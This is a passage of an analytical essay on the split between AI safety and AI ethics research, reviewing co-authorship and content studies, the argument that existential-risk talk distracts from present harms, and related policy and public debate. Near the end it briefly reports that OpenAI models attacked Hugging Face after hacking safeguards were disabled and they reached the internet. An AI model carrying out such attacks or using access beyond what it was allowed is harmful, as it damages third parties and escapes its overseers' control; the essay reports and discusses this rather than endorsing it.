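Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected those that used at least one safety or ethics term from a list, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, about 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent both.

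Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out those with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people in the same field. The figure would be about half if the fields were about equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to field. Safety and ethics authors were also further apart in the network than chance would predict. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were connected by five links or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

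The 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates the separation. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields. Yet the percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network are exactly consistent with there being only two kinds of author, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. If so, the figure either omits the people most likely to connect the fields or doesn't count them as connectors.

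Their other main finding is that the connections depend on very few people. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections, but their results measure researchers, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of researchers lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most research networks have a few people with a great many co-authors, and most paths run through them whatever the subject, so the finding reveals little about ethics and safety in particular.

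Co-authorship is also a narrow test, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, because people can read and use each other's work without writing together. They did not compare the separation between ethics and safety with that between two other neighbouring fields, so some of it may be ordinary specialisation.

### Ignoring rather than fighting

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety dated up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no comparable conferences of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

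A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how far the paper dealt with the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it brought the two fields' concerns into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a 3 or 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high or low. They left out 19 papers because they could not get the full text.

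| Group | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but their measure also counts papers that simply keep to their own subject, such as the inner workings of neural networks. It also counts papers that cite the other field only in passing, as 21 per cent of all ethics papers and 34 per cent of all safety papers did.

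The scores are also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not a fully independent check. Their sample included only 100 papers that the model had first classed as disengaged. If the model had wrongly put even 2 per cent of papers in that group, the true number in the other three groups would be about 230 instead of 163, which is still under 7 per cent of the total.

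Errors of that size would not change what the result means for Baum's argument. He thought the two sides were wasting energy on their quarrel, but fewer than one paper in a hundred was confrontational. Among the 91 papers that engaged closely with the other field, bridging was almost twice as common as confrontation. Even if researchers stopped writing hostile papers altogether, they would free very little time for joint work. So the case for reconciliation has to rest on how much the joint projects would achieve, since there is little hostility to stop, at least in research papers.

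The quarrel may well take place outside journals. Baum's own examples came from an op-ed, interviews and conference remarks, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their collection may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers post. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, written after consulting members of both communities, says that newspapers and social media overstated the conflict. But it also records real grievances, which can sour relations without ever appearing in a journal. People in ethics complained that companies had fired colleagues for raising concerns about harm, and people in safety complained of mockery that could hurt their careers.

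The limited confrontation between the two fields comes more from the ethics side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright. Häggström, whose research is mostly on the safety side, had expected both communities to tell each other to step back, but found that the calls came overwhelmingly from ethics. Safety researchers more often mention the other field without discussing its arguments, which is more polite but does not bring the two closer.

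### Sharing problems and keeping two fields

Roytburg and Miller want to combine the fields into a single discipline, with joint conference tracks and shared tests. One such test would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want only to connect particular research problems, and they leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should come together.

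They argue that the two fields already study many of the same problems without sharing what they learn. Both try to explain how AI systems reach their outputs. Both also study how systems handle data unlike their training data, though safety researchers look for failures in performance and ethics researchers look for unfairness. People who work separately may rediscover each other's methods, and may miss problems that only appear when safety and ethics are studied together. For instance, some ways of making a language model less toxic have also biased it against marginalised groups, and a safety team that tested only for toxicity would not notice the bias.

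Most of the bridging papers do not cover that kind of technical work. About 30 per cent of them deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making systems robust against errors and attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. Robustness was part of Amodei's agenda, Baum's one example of joint technical research. Joint work on it may still be possible, but the overlap in subject matter has not been enough to bring it about.

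Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also give reasons for staying apart. Separate communities can follow different lines of inquiry without weakening them to suit each other. Researchers who keep out of the dispute can focus on technical work and avoid risking their funding in a political fight. Groups that merely coexist can still present a united front to regulators. Confrontation can also expose whose evidence counts and who decides which problems deserve money, much of which Crawford had asked about in 2016. Some proposals from the two fields may also be incompatible, and a compromise could be weaker than either.

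## Does concern about existential risk distract from present harms?

Baum's proposal assumes that presentists can work with futurists without making the problems they care about worse. If the distraction argument is right, articles, grants and hearings about extinction take the place of ones about biased software, and presentists who work with futurists make the competing subject more respectable. Joint projects would then have to gain enough support for presentists' work to make up for what it loses. Baum's plan to change the field's norms would increase that loss, since he expected the new norms to turn some presentists into futurists.

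The argument is about existential risk as a subject, which is narrower than either futurism or AI safety.

### How the argument came back

Crawford had called superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and many critics repeated the charge after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of language models, whose authors soon criticised it. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some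 of us don't have," she said. Another, Timnit Gebru, runs the research institute DAIR, which published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Its four signatories wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They asked whether the signers thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the executives should shut their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. The executives clearly weren't going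 to do that, which suggested that they thought the danger less urgent than the statement implied.

That June, the journal Nature joined in with an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. It compared the talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" and said that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) criticized the editorial. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argued that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit for AI, he suggested the standard of commercial aviation, which he put at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone dismissing the danger would have to be about that sure it is not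 real, and Price did not believe that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that certain.

Price's rule is a good reason for somebody to study the danger, but it is no guide to how many people should study it or how much of a minister's week it should take up, which is what the distraction argument is about. Price does expose an assumption in the word "distraction", though. People who think AI may well kill everyone would call a shift of attention towards that danger good sense. A critic who calls it a distraction must already have decided that the danger is small, or that nobody can do much about it.

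### Who sets the agenda and who gets the money

The charge of distraction is harder to answer when it is about power. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by four AI researchers, points out that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A subject that already gets more attention can therefore keep it, whether or not it deserves to. The choice of subject also affects who counts as an expert. Ministers worried about faulty software in a benefits office might consult claimants, lawyers and social scientists, but if they are worried about machines that nobody has built yet, the obvious people to consult are the companies trying to build them. Those companies may then ask for rules that cover future systems and cost them little today, and researchers may move to the subjects that attract grants. All of this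 could happen even if the public cared no less about bias.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies draw attention to enormous future harms so that present ones look small. He thinks this tactic is new; tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by saying that more research was needed. As evidence, he points out that American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. But in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. Within months she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

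The contrast between before and after is less clear than this suggests, because the White House report of October 2016 had already discussed fears of superintelligence and concluded that they should have little impact on policy. Officials had therefore known about the idea for years, and the change was that they began to take it seriously. Lobbying could explain that, but so could ChatGPT, which made very capable AI look much closer. Von der Leyen may also have wanted a weaker law for ordinary economic reasons.

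### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) tried to test the charge in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* by writing it out as a formal argument. The paper appeared online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. Risto Uuk, one of its seven authors, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully.

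The group collected the argument from the popular press. Gebru had called the extinction story a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, had also said that current problems deserved full attention. His support complicates the view that the industry gains from talk of extinction, because it suggests that a technology company may also find it convenient to talk about current problems.

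In their January 2025 preprint, Swoboda and colleagues give the argument two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that these effects would distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Is talk of existential risk the cause? | Would it distract? |
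|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Money could go to both kinds of problem |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not. They already had power and money | It could, but companies in other industries do the same |
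| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians write bills about future AI | The evidence points the other way | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported". They allow that there could be some distraction, and give an example of a real trade-off. Someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias and toxic language from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that work useless for preventing it.

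The verdict is fair on investment but less convincing on executives. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the risks. That shows companies can be powerful without talk of extinction, but it doesn't explain why AI executives would play up the risks of their products, which is what Kayser-Bril wanted to explain. Executives could owe their influence mainly to money and still gain some more by talking about a subject on which they are the experts. The paper relies on a couple of incidents as evidence of companies' tactics, including Google's apology for biased pictures from its image generator, but a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk about the future.

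The paper shows that critics have not proved that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, but it does not rule it out. Nobody knows what governments would have done about bias if the pause letter had never appeared.

### California's laws

The preprint drew part of its evidence about politicians from California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. If either concern lost out that year, it was the long-term one.

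In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on both catastrophic risks and present harms. In September he approved SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he approved SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. So a legislature can pass both kinds of law within a few weeks, although this doesn't show whether California's would have passed stronger laws on present harms if it had ignored catastrophic risks.

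In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that it was too broad and put burdens on businesses. A year earlier he had vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, partly out of worry that it would burden the state's AI companies. The presentthe bill and the futurist bill therefore met much the same opposition, and neither side defeated the other's bill. That is encouraging for Baum, because it gives the two sides a reason to lobby together.

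### What happened to attention and money

Swoboda and colleagues took much of their other evidence from a late 2023 review of what happened in the months after the pause letter. The review covered policy, web searches, social media followers, grants, and the comparison with environmentalism.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside more extreme dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

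Google search data showed no clear pattern. In a statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a 0.3 fall in searches about copyright and a 0.3 rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumed that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when AI was always in the news. Meanwhile, prominent critics such as Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before.

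The grants bear most directly on the argument because they involve money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised Ford's yearly support from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford also raised its yearly support for Gebru's institute from about $333,000 to $550,000. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may have been under way before extinction was in the news. Money for present harms can also grow while its share of the total shrinks, which would matter to a critic who thinks the harms are growing as fast as the industry.

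The comparison with environmentalism doesn't settle whether concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. Few people complain that concern about climate change distracts from the loss of habitats, but that could be because few environmentalists care only about habitats.

### What the experiments measured

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the best-known test of the argument, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite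 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

The alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third. If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, those ratings should have fallen. Whatever they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

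One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing, this difference just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way, so that result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42.

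The third experiment was not an exact repeat of the second, though, because participants rated all the statements instead of one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome. Both experiments reminded participants of immediate harms by asking about them, whereas the worry about distraction is that people stop thinking of them. Ratings also don't force participants to choose between risks, as a newspaper editor must when filling a front page, because they can give every risk a ten. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the earlier experiments, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

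The title of Hoes and colleagues' paper is stronger than their conclusion, which is that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that long-term discussion is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That seems right for people who have just read five headlines, but the experiments could not test the effects of reading such headlines for years, or the effects on people who control budgets.

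In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose among 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

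If warnings of extinction move people so little, they probably were not taking much public support away from campaigns about jobs and children. But the survey measured which slogans people preferred, not whether they signed anything. It also took place almost a year before such warnings dominated the news in September 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who are themselves worried about extinction, recommend campaigning on harms people already care about, an approach Baum would recognise. They hope to win measures such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit that such a campaign might stall after winning something small, like an age limit for chatbots. A presentist could welcome the help and still notice that their cause is again being used to advance someone else's.

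Neither study measured how foundations spend money or what legislators prioritize. A government can prioritize extinction risk even when the public worries more about bias.

### The British institute that dropped bias

Britain seems to be an example. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

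An institute created out of fear of catastrophe had pushed out work on bias, which a believer in the distraction argument might say they had predicted, but the timing doesn't fit a simple version of that argument. The announcement came three days after an international AI summit in Paris where, according to Brookings, policymakers moved away from the previous two years' focus on existential risk. If concern about extinction had been pushing out work on bias, that work should have been safer as the concern faded.

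The institute's new list of subjects doesn't suggest that fear of superintelligence drove the change either. The list includes fraud and the sexual abuse of children, which are present harms, and the institute gained a team to work on criminal misuse. The government kept the present harms that belong to policing and national security and dropped bias, which had become politically contentious. The Trump administration had just taken office and was hostile to work on bias in AI, and British ministers wanted good relations with it as well as economic growth. Those two aims are likelier causes, although ministers did not give good relations with the administration as a reason.

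Concern about existential risk may still have played an indirect part. Because the government had built its main technical body for AI around extreme dangers, bias was always a secondary subject there and so was easy to cut. But without that concern, the institute might never have existed. Bias research lost out overall only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on it, and nothing suggests that it would.

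### The quarrel in autumn 2026

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Baum had met on the podcast ten years earlier, called for a slowdown.

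The British science writer Philip Ball (2026) said in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that lawmakers should be dealing urgently with fraud, AI-made images of child abuse, breaches of copyright and deepfakes. He repeated the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's suggestion that talk of extinction may be a smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it. In a later article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complained that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of debate.

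Ethan Mollick, a business professor at Wharton, made a milder complaint in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he wants governments to work out now how to encourage uses of AI that help workers instead of replacing them. He fears a panic about everyone dying will leave no room to discuss anything else. He may be right about that autumn's news, but he gave no measurements to support his impression.

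In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the widely read blogger Scott Alexander replied to people who thought AI companies were raising the alarm for profit. He pointed out that researchers with no stake in the companies were just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Amodei had been discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology.

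Proof that Amodei believed in the danger in 2013 is a good answer to the accusation of bad faith. It does little against Ball's argument, since he had already said that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. A sincere warning can displace other news from the front page as easily as a cynical one, so proof of sincerity is not evidence about what newspapers left out in 2026.

Ball's more useful complaint is that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from the company to blame, even when the harm being discussed is a present one. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that July, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. The remedy would be to hold companies responsible when they fail to contain their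 systems. People who fear extinction have good reason to want that too, and they could support it without agreeing with Ball about whether the attack was an ordinary security failure or a warning of something worse.
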